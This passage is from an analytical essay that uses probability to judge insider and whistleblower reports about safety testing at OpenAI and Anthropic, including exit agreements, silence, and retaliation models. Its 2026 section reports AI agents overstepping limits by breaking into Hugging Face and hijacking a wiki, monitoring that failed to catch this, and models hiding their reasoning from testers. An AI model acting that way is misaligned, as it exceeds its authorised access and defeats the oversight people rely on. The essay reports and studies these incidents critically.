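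Participants in the experiment also relied much less on the sources when they learned that the sources shared a weakness. After all three economists had spoken, the average probability of a crash was 0.65. It dropped to 0.32 when participants learned that all three had studied at the same bad school, and to 0.55 when the school was a good one. Reports from several employees who trained or worked together raise the same difficulty.

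These results suggest that people's instincts are already roughly right. But the participants had no stake in Valium or salmon, while many people who follow AI companies have firm views about them. Also, none of the experiments tested whether participants discounted an unlikely report twice.

### Access, competence and honesty

A single number for trust in an employee combines three questions: whether he was in a position to observe what he describes (access), whether he could understand it (competence), and whether he is trying to tell the truth about it (honesty). Madsen and colleagues separate expertise from trustworthiness and point out that a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. For insider reports, access should also be judged separately, because large companies restrict who can see what, and an expert elsewhere in the company may know no more about a test than an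 outsider does.

A report is reliable in the model's sense only if the employee has access, competence and honesty. Suppose an observer puts access at 0.80 and both competence and honesty at 0.90, and treats them as independent. Then r is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.65, and with a still at 0.2 the report has a ratio of about 10. If she learns that the employee worked on another team and lowers access to 0.30, leaving competence and honesty at 0.90, r falls to 0.24 and the ratio to 2.6.

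An employee with a grievance and full access to the test log may be a better source than a scrupulously honest one who heard about the tests secondhand. Companies and commentators tend to argue about honesty, perhaps because readers find motives more interesting than who had access to what.

The three also differ in what a failure implies for later reports. If an employee invented an allegation, the observer should doubt everything else he says. If he misunderstood a technical record, she should doubt what he says about similar records. If he was honestly mistaken about something he could not see, she has learned very little about his reliability about things he can see. For example, Reuters' sources may have been wrong about why OpenAI's directors acted and still be excellent witnesses to an experiment in their own laboratory.

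### Hume, Reid and Coady on an anonymous employee

In the models, the observer chooses the starting value of r, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that choice should be based on. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that our only reason to believe witnesses is our experience that their reports usually turn out to be true. He also argued that the more improbable an event is, the stronger the testimony for it has to be.

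A reader cannot check an anonymous employee's track record. A follower of Hume would therefore look at the track record of a wider group, such as unnamed sources in the same newspaper or employees who make safety complaints in other industries. If that record is poor or missing, she should stay close to her prior.

Thomas Reid replied in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people could never learn anything if they waited for such proof. He held that we naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell us, and that experience of deceit later restrains this belief. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar default of trust in *Testimony* (1992). He argued that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what others have told them, and that our evidence of people's reliability is itself largely testimony. For example, someone who wants to know how often a newspaper's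 anonymous sources have been right will have to rely mostly on newspapers.

Reid and Coady would advise the observer to believe the employee unless she has a specific reason not to. Anonymity alone is a weak reason, since fear of retaliation can explain it. How much she trusts the employee makes a large difference. With a at 0.2, trust of 0.80 raises the probability of a lapse from 0.10 to 0.70, while trust of 0.20 raises it only to 0.20.

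Elizabeth Fricker argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer should watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence instead of trusting freely. A newspaper's readers can't watch an anonymous employee this way, so they have to rely on the reporter, who can. How much they trust the employee's account should depend on what the reporter tells them about his role and how she checked what he said.

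Default trust has another problem in these disputes: it extends to the company, whose system cards and denials are also testimony. An observer who believes everyone until she has a reason for doubt will believe both that the developer ran the test and that it didn't, and the contradiction gives her a reason to doubt both speakers. Hume's demand for a track record also applies to both sides, and if nobody has compared a developer's system cards with its internal records, it has little more of a track record than its anonymous critic.

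Either way, she still has to ask which of the two had access to the facts in dispute.

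## OpenAI's exit agreements and the meaning of silence

A developer's own staff have the best access to its tests, but most never discuss them in public. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Such a promise could stop former employees from reporting that an important test was skipped, so their silence is weaker evidence that none was, even at a company with hundreds of technical employees.

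### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Piper thought these were likely worth millions of dollars. This kind of promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than ordinary confidentiality because it covers opinions as well as secrets.

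Altman replied the next day in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published a second story based on leaked company documents. In a 23 May memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed.

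OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it. According to Quartz, the company made an exception for mutual clauses, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Senior people with good lawyers might negotiate a mutual clause, so those still bound may include some who knew the most.

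Piper's report was much easier to settle than most insider reports because the evidence was a standard document, many people had copies, and OpenAI conceded the main point within a week. Reports about safety testing are harder to check because few people keep copies of test logs when they resign.

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's shares may well be true, but it doesn't show that the clause had no effect, because OpenAI would have had no reason to enforce the clause if everyone complied with it.

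### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while governments lack effective oversight, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. They did not allege any particular lapse.

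The letter asked companies to make four commitments. They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel exists, employees should try it before going public.

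Time counted eleven signatories from OpenAI. The four who still worked there all withheld their names, although OpenAI had promised twelve days earlier not to take away vested shares. The exit terms were probably not their only worry, since a current employee can also lose her job, a promotion or a good reference.

Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Their letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter also asked the SEC to review OpenAI's current efforts to comply, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive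 non-disclosure agreements* (2024). For an outside observer, a restriction on talking to regulators matters more than a ban on talking to newspapers, because a regulator may be able to demand the test logs.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman a month later to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, and how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. A low number would be hard to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to disclose or might have been afraid to ask their employer for permission.

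### What silence is worth

Suppose ten employees would know if a developer had skipped a test, and the observer's prior probability that it did is 0.10. Assume for now that each employee decides independently whether to speak and that nobody would invent a lapse, so all ten would stay silent if there was none. If each would speak with probability 0.20 after a real lapse, the probability that all ten would stay silent is 0.80 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore about 0.11, and the observer's probability of a lapse falls from 0.10 to about 0.01.

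If each of the ten witnesses had only a 0.02 probability of speaking up after a lapse, there would be a 0.82 probability that all ten stayed silent. Their silence would then lower her probability of a lapse only to about 0.08.

| Chance that each witness would speak after a lapse | Chance that all ten stay silent after a lapse | Probability of a lapse, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
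| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

If fear lowers each witness's probability of speaking from 0.20 to 0.02, it takes about 110 witnesses instead of ten to make silence equally informative.

If an observer lowered her probability of some lapse from 0.10 to 0.01 before May 2024 because OpenAI's former staff were silent, she should have moved most of the way back to 0.10 when she read Piper's story. The exit agreements meant that the silence had never been a good reason for confidence. She could make this update without treating the agreements as evidence of bad testing, since a company might use such clauses simply to avoid embarrassing interviews.

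Silence also becomes more informative as time passes. Kokotajlo made his public claim about the India test roughly a year and a half after it took place, so a reader reassured by six months of silence would have been reassured too early.

The assumption that witnesses decide independently is also doubtful, because the same contract may bind them all. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that all the staff are free to speak and that an agreement restrains them all. Each witness has a 0.20 chance of reporting a lapse if free and a 0.02 chance if restrained. If she uses the average of 0.11 for every witness, she overstates how reassuring silence is and lowers her probability of a lapse to 0.03. The correct calculation averages the chances that everyone stays silent about a lapse, which are 0.11 if the staff are free and 0.82 if they are restrained, and leaves her at 0.05.

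How much a lone report should change our beliefs depends partly on whether the reporter's colleagues were free to speak. Suppose each witness who is free to speak would report a real lapse with probability 0.20 and a lapse that didn't happen with probability 0.01, while an exit agreement lowers these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.001. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 20 in both cases, but the silence of the other witnesses is also evidence. If one of ten witnesses reports a lapse and all ten were free to speak, the combined ratio is only about 3, which raises a prior probability of 0.10 to about 0.25. If all ten were under an agreement, the ratio is about 17 and the probability rises to about 0.65. A company that restricts its staff therefore can't fairly defend itself by pointing out that only one of them has complained.

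How much silence reveals depends on what employees are allowed to say, and OpenAI's promises of May 2024 are a poor guide to that in 2026. They did not bind Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and OpenAI may have changed its own terms since. To judge silence at any of these five companies, an observer would need to see its current agreements, including whether they cover criticism, who is exempt, and whether staff can go to a regulator without permission. A lack of complaints about such agreements is weak evidence that none exist, since OpenAI's own terms forbade people to mention them. If the terms are unknown, the observer should use a range for the chance of speaking. As that chance rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the probability of a lapse falls from 0.08 to 0.01.

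### When speaking has a price

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement at the risk of losing his shares, and people often cite such sacrifices as a reason to believe someone. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is informative because people of one kind are more willing than people of another to make the sacrifice it requires. The need for a sacrifice raises the likelihood ratio of an insider's report only if it deters false reports more than true ones.

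Suppose that, with no financial penalty for speaking, an employee would report a safety lapse with probability 0.20 if it happened and 0.02 if it didn't. A report is then 10 times as likely if the lapse is real, so it raises a prior probability of 0.10 to 0.53. Adding a financial penalty could have any of three effects.

| Effect of the price | Reports a real lapse | Reports an imaginary lapse | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lapse |
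|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Deters false reports more | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Deters both equally | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Deters true reports more | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.18 |

A penalty deters false reports more than true ones when it depends on the report being wrong. Examples are the penalty for perjury and the damage to a named source's reputation when a published log contradicts their account. An employee who loses shares for criticising the company loses them whether or not her criticism is accurate. The threat of that loss can still help separate true reports from false ones if people who know of a real lapse feel a stronger duty to speak than people who just dislike their manager.

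The last row of the table can also occur. A careful witness with a mortgage may decide that reporting one skipped test isn't worth losing her savings, while someone who is already rich, or too angry to care about money, speaks anyway. If angry people are also more careless with facts, the financial penalty for speaking silences the more reliable witnesses.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he sincerely wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. But he took that risk when he left, and it did not depend on his later claim about India. By the time he spoke to the New York Times in June, OpenAI had also said it would not cancel anyone's shares. The refusal should raise an observer's estimate of his honesty, but it does not fix the main weakness of the India claim, which is that he had it second-hand.

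### Motives on both sides

Aix-Marseille School of Economics' *Whistle-blowing is not just necessary, it’s also measurable* notes that self-interest and espionage are the usual charges against whistleblowers. It describes work by Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro on how to tell disclosures in the public interest from malicious ones, in order to decide which are legitimate and deserve protection. That distinction doesn't settle whether a test took place, because a malicious employee can be telling the truth.

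An insider's motive matters only if it changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose a grievance makes an employee more likely to allege a lapse, so that the chance of a report rises from 0.20 to 0.25 if there was a lapse and from 0.02 to 0.07 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 3.6. With a prior of 0.10, the report then raises the probability of a lapse to 0.28 instead of 0.53.

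She also needs to ask where the grievance came from. If a tester warned her managers about a skipped test and they then passed her over for promotion, her grievance arose from the lapse. Discounting her report because of that grievance would penalise people who raised their concerns internally first.

A former employee who now works for a rival developer has a commercial reason to damage her old employer, but she also depends less on its goodwill, so she may be freer to report something true. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may interpret an ordinary schedule change as recklessness, but people with that belief also seek out jobs in safety testing, where they can see the records. Their convictions are a stronger reason to doubt their verdicts ("the testing was inadequate") than their plain observations ("the log shows no run").

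Wanting publicity can explain a report only if the person making it gives their name. The six anonymous signatories of the open letter gained no personal fame by signing, though they also took less risk.

Equity usually gives employees a reason to keep quiet. If a scandal lowers the company's value, a shareholder who reports a lapse loses money, so the report resembles an admission against interest. Equity is also a reason to discount current employees' public assurances about the company's testing. Executives and spokespeople have more at stake, including a launch date, a funding round and their own jobs. An observer who discounts an allegation because the employee holds a grudge should also consider the motives behind the company's denial.

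### A model of whistleblowing under threat

The calculations so far treat the chance that an insider speaks as fixed, but a company can influence it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this as a game with three players. The principal, who might be an AI regulator, wants to stop misconduct but can't observe it. The agent, perhaps a manager under pressure to launch, may misbehave. The monitor, perhaps a tester, sees what the agent does and can send the principal a message that nobody can verify.

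The manager can't read the tester's message, but he notices when the regulator intervenes. He can therefore threaten to retaliate against the tester if an inspector ever arrives.

Suppose the regulator inspects every time a tester complains and at no other time. This policy wastes no inspections, but each inspection proves to the manager that the tester complained, so he can threaten to retaliate against her if one happens. If the threat is frightening enough, she keeps quiet, no inspector comes, and he never has to carry it out. The regulator then sees no complaints and no retaliation, which is also what it would see if every test had been done properly.

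Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a successful policy must garble the monitor's information: the principal deliberately weakens the link between messages and interventions. Suppose the regulator inspects after 80% of complaints and also inspects 30% of developers without a complaint. If a manager thought there was a 20% chance that his tester had complained, an inspector's arrival raises that probability only to 40% by Bayes' rule, so he can't be sure that the tester complained.

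The threat has also become more damaging to the manager himself. To keep it credible, he would have to punish his tester after every inspection, including the 30% that occur when she has obeyed him. He would lose good staff and perhaps face lawsuits for nothing, so some managers will not make the threat at all.

The muted policy has drawbacks, because the regulator ignores a fifth of the complaints and inspects many developers that did nothing wrong. Suppose 10 developers in 100 have a lapse. Under the fully responsive policy, if the managers at all ten silence their testers, the regulator inspects none of the ten. Under the muted policy, if half of those managers give up their threats, five testers complain. The regulator can expect to inspect four of those five developers and one or two of the other five, plus 27 developers without a lapse. The same number of random inspections would catch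 only about three lapses.

The model also explains why a regulator can't tell whether its policy works from the number of complaints alone. Suppose ten of the 100 developers have a lapse, half of the testers who see a lapse report it, and the regulator receives five complaints. The regulator then doubles the fine, and complaints fall to two. The fine may have worked, so that only four developers had lapses and half of their testers still reported them. Or there may still have been ten lapses, but managers with more to lose made stronger threats, and only one tester in five dared to report one.

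The paper shows that a principal can still evaluate a policy from such messages if it designs the policy with this problem in mind. In the example, the regulator could begin with inspection rates of 0.40 after a complaint and 0.15 without one, and later double both. The manager could infer just as much from an inspection about whether his tester had complained under either pair of rates, so a fall in complaints after the change would more likely be due to fewer lapses than to greater fear.

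### Testing the idea on factory workers

Garbling can also protect people who answer a survey. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers telephoned 2,245 workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened or harassed them. Some workers answered directly. For others, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". A worker whose supervisor saw a "yes" beside her name could say that the computer had put it there, and the researchers could still estimate the true total.

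When asked directly, 1.8% of workers reported sexual harassment. With garbling, the estimate was 7.7%. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to 5.7%, and reports of threats from 9.9% to 13.6%.

If the garbling didn't encourage false reports, at most about a quarter of sexually harassed workers reported it when asked directly (1.8 divided by 7.7 is 0.23). That is close to the highest chance of speaking in the table on silence. Accusing an AI developer in a newspaper takes more courage than answering a confidential survey, as these workers did, so the lower rows of that table are probably more realistic for public allegations.

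Victims in the study were also fairly isolated. In production teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did. A rule requiring two witnesses would have missed most cases. A supervisor may harass one person in private, but a whole team may notice a skipped safety test, so the finding applies less directly to skipped tests.

The method needs the automatic step. Under Warner's 1965 proposal, respondents randomise their own answers, so people who fear retaliation can simply answer "no". Chassang and Zehnder argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that such designs should in theory do no better than asking directly. Their laboratory experiments confirmed that automatic garbling improves the information people give, but did not fully support the theory.

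An auditor could use the same method at an AI developer. Suppose the auditor asks 200 employees whether they know of a skipped test, and the system changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 10 people answer "yes", the system adds 38 more, for a total of 48. The auditor knows that 38 were added and can subtract them to recover the 10. If a manager saw the list, any given "yes" would have only about a one in five chance of being real.

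### How well the model fits AI developers

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI developers well. Testers know things that outsiders can't check, and their employer can hurt them. OpenAI's exit agreement put the threat in writing and attached it to most of some employees' equity in the company, which made it more credible than a manager's hint.

But the manager in the model has to infer from an inspection that someone complained, while OpenAI used its exit agreement to threaten punishment for criticism itself. Random inspections don't help an employee who wants to speak publicly under her own name. They help only if she can report in confidence, which is why the open letter's request for an anonymous channel matters. Even an anonymous channel may not be enough, since a company can often guess the source when only three people saw a log.

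Newspapers are poorly suited to the principal's role. They have no inspectors, and they can't protect a source by printing a random selection of false allegations. A detailed story also reveals much of the source's message. The more detail a reporter prints to convince readers that the source had access, the more easily the company can identify the source.

The model has one monitor, while a developer may have dozens. Having more witnesses should make intimidation harder, but it doesn't always solve the problem. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, a preliminary paper by Pei and Strulovici (2020), considers a court that adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence, without establishing which. If the punishment is severe and witnesses fear retaliation, their reports can become almost uninformative. Offenders respond by spreading out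 their offences, so a witness who has seen one expects the others to have seen nothing and fears being the only accuser. When a developer is accused of rushing several tests, this is a reason to assess each allegation separately before adding them up.

The advice to respond weakly applies to a principal's actions, not to anyone's beliefs. A private citizen can give the report its full likelihood ratio because her opinion doesn't expose the tester to retaliation. A legislator with the same opinion has power over the developer, so she should consider what her response would reveal to the company. If she calls for an audit only after a complaint, the audit identifies the complainer. If she supports routine audits, including some at developers nobody has accused, a manager who sees the auditors arrive can't conclude that one of his testers talked.

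## Staff warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and explained why in a signed essay in The Atlantic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in September. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside both companies.

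Most of the about thirty insiders who gave warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were not accusing the companies of neglecting their safety tests, though the headlines alone might give that impression.

### Observations, judgements and forecasts

An observation is something the source saw, heard or did, such as reading a log or sending an email. A judgement is the source's evaluation of the facts, for example that a test was careless. A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet. A source can report a lapse only through an observation, because a lapse is an event.

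| Report | Observation | Judgement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Two employees warned executives about monitoring, and no new protocols followed | OpenAI did not prioritise security | More disclosures are probable |
| Robinson's essay | He oversaw safety reports for 12 launches | OpenAI is not careful enough | Failures will become more serious as AI improves |
| Coxon's resignation | He has not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Neither company is acting responsibly | Companies under pressure to race will cut corners |
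| Mills | Some internal models hid their reasoning | Many unreleased models are too dangerous to release | Executives will choose profits over safety |

Only the first row records an observation resembling a lapse. Mills's story describes model behavior that the companies' own tests seem to have revealed. Her sources also said that the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough for the public, which suggests that the tests were finding problems. But if models can hide their reasoning from testers, even a complete test, honestly run, may miss something.

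Coxon's observation slightly favours Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would. A critic has little reason to hide a compromise he has seen. But he had worked there for only four months, on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If he had a 10% chance of noticing a lapse that occurred, an observer who had put the probability of a lapse at 0.10 would lower it only to about 0.09.

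He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right, and the same is true of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence about past testing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, according to Financial Express. Either man could hold his view and still believe that his employer had run every test it promised, because both doubt that anyone knows how to control much more capable systems. Such forecasts may justify stricter rules, but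 they should barely change the probability that a particular test took place.

### What the emails establish

The three claims in the New York Times story rest on different evidence. The newspaper viewed messages in which the employees said OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. It also reported that executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. It relied on the workers' word for the claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols.

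The messages are much better evidence than memories would be, because after a breach people easily remember a vague worry as a precise prediction, while an email written months earlier stays the same. Readers can therefore be almost certain that the employees gave the warning. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article, which might make it keener to run such a story. But OpenAI could easily expose a misquoted email, so the lawsuit is a poor reason to doubt that the messages exist.

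OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster". The story quotes no denial of the emails or of the executives' answer, and a general reply like this gives an observer little information.

Even if all three claims are true, they don't quite establish a lapse. OpenAI ran the tests, and the complaint is that nobody watched the models closely enough during them. That would be a lapse only if OpenAI had promised closer monitoring.

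### Selection after the event

Reporters looked into OpenAI's security after the breach, and at a large company they can nearly always find a warning from staff. As an illustration, someone on staff might warn before 90% of inadequate tests and 60% of adequate ones. These rates are plausible because testers' job is to look for problems, and they rarely get all the time they want. The existence of a warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.60, or only 1.5, and would raise the probability that the monitoring was inadequate from 0.10 to 0.14.

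The ratio is so low because many people could have given the warning. If 50 testers decide independently, the figures above imply that each has a 4.5% chance of warning before an inadequate test and a 1.8% chance before an adequate one. The ratio would be about 2.5 if an observer picked one tester in advance and then learned that this tester had warned. It is 1.5 if the observer learns that at least one of the 50 warned, and still only about 1.6 if the observer learns that exactly two did.

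On the same figures, a complete absence of warnings would be more informative. It would occur before 10% of inadequate tests and 40% of adequate ones, a ratio of one quarter, so it would lower the probability that a test was inadequate from 0.10 to 0.03. However, outsiders seldom learn that nobody objected.

The emails were about monitoring, so the likelihood ratio should be somewhat higher on that question. If staff complain about monitoring before 45% of badly monitored tests and 15% of well monitored ones, the ratio is 3 and the probability of poor monitoring rises to 0.25. The match between the emails and the breach is weaker evidence on the broader question of whether OpenAI neglects its testing, because reporters already knew what had failed. After a breach through a stolen password, they would have looked for emails about passwords and might well have found some.

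Warnings seem to have been common at OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Those concerns were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets. Such a long record of complaints may well mean that security was weak throughout, but a single complaint reveals less about a particular test when staff complain often.

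According to the same story, some former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, and an observer would learn more from what the employees had expected beforehand.

The executives' refusal to act on the warning is also subject to selection, because nobody writes about the warnings that managers heeded. Imagine two developers whose staff each send 40 warnings a year. A careful developer rejects four of them and a careless one rejects 30. If each rejected warning has a 20% chance of resembling some later breach, the careful developer will have at least one that does with probability 0.59, and the careless developer will almost certainly have one. Such a warning is therefore about 1.7 times as likely to exist at the careless developer, which raises the probability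 that the developer's testing is generally unreliable from 0.20 to 0.30. The observer can't tell from this story how many warnings OpenAI rejected. The company could help its case by publishing how many it heeded and how many it rejected.

### What the breach adds

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of AI agents' skill at cyberattacks, and hundreds of the agents took part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

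This is far stronger evidence of poor monitoring than the emails. Suppose 2% of badly monitored tests lead to a breach that goes unnoticed for a week, compared with 0.05% of well monitored ones. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so the breach alone raises the probability of inadequate monitoring from 0.10 to 0.82. Adding the warning raises it to 0.87 if the warning's likelihood ratio is 1.5, or to 0.93 if it is 3. OpenAI's own account of the failure should raise it further.

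OpenAI published that account on 26 August, a month before the Times story, so a reader who had followed the news should have been nearly sure by late September that the monitoring was poor. She should not have counted the breach as further evidence of this when the story mentioned it. The new information in the story was that executives had known of the concern and gone ahead.

The breach also makes the two employees more credible, though less than it first appears. If staff had warned about ten different weaknesses, a breach involving any one of them would have made someone seem to have predicted it. The actual breach also doesn't show that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by doing what the two employees wanted.

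The outside investigation can't settle whether OpenAI ignored its staff. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI by two members of METR's staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
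- what the agents did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- how they collaborated
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour

OpenAI requested the last question and set the date range, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also didn't try to establish whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. None of their questions was about staff warnings, and emails sent months earlier would have fallen outside the dates covered. The report would probably contain nothing about ignored warnings whether or not there had been any, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

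Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The company did not pay them. But they had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and checked only some excerpts themselves. They warned that this analysis probably contained errors they had not caught. The Decoder reports that METR wanted such investigations to go further, by looking for root causes and assessing whether the developer's fixes would address them, which could take weeks or months.

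Another incident shows how much easier it is to confirm an observation. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, and Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that the company knew too. OpenAI confirmed the incident once Reuters had published, so readers no longer had to decide how far to trust the employees on whether it had happened.

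### Robinson's judgement

An observer judging an anonymous tester's report mainly needs to know whether the tester saw the log and is telling the truth about it. These questions matter less for Robinson. The Indian Express reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Few people were better placed to see how the company tested its models, and his resignation suggests that he is sincere. The observer still needs to know what standard Robinson is applying and whether better testing would have changed his verdict.

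Robinson wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wants AI developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. A developer could run every test it claims to run and still fall far short of that standard.

Suppose someone in Robinson's position would publish such an essay with probability 0.10 if the company's testing was generally unreliable and 0.04 if it was reliable. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, and the probability that OpenAI's testing is unreliable rises from 0.20 to 0.38. But if his standards are so high that the probability of his writing it at a reliable developer is 0.08, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises only to 0.24. Because Robinson also called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry", his essay is a better reason to worry about AI developers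 as a group than to think OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

His criticism is more believable because some of it applies to his own work. But neither The Indian Express nor Financial Express mentions a specific test that he says OpenAI skipped. That is weak evidence that he knew of none, since he may have had to keep such details confidential. The essay should therefore change the observer's opinion of OpenAI's testing in general much more than their estimate of the probability of any one lapse.

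OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This has some support, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in September and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But both decisions followed serious incidents, and Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI waits for problems before strengthening its safeguards.

The Times also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI about two years earlier. He blamed the incidents on "very bad security" and sloppy training at the company, though he thought other AI companies were not much better. He knows the subject well, but unless current staff had told him more, he was judging the 2026 tests largely from the same public reports as everyone else.

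### Counting sources who know one another

The remaining difficulty is how to count several sources. In the simple model from the Q* case, one report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability of a lapse from 0.10 to 0.40. A second report with the same ratio, from an independent source, raises it to 0.80.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the second source is merely repeating the first. A repeater says "lapse" whatever the truth is, while a source with her own information says it with probability 0.60 if the lapse is real and 0.10 if it isn't. Once the first source has spoken, the chance that the second agrees is therefore

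- if the lapse is real: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80
- if it is not real: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55

The second report's ratio is 0.80/0.55, or about 1.5, and the probability of a lapse rises only from 0.40 to about 0.49.

| Chance that the second source is repeating the first | Ratio of the second report | Probability of a lapse after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
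| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Even a small chance that the second source is repeating the first greatly reduces what it adds. If that chance is one in four, the second source adds less than half as much as an independent one would.

Colleagues who attend the same meetings can easily repeat one another without knowing it. If a manager tells 20 people that a test ran late, a reporter could later find several sources who sincerely describe the delay, and all of them would be wrong if the manager was. Coxon told Wired that he had heard the phrases "crunch time" and "endgame" inside Anthropic, and Robinson wrote that he agreed with other staff who had recently left.

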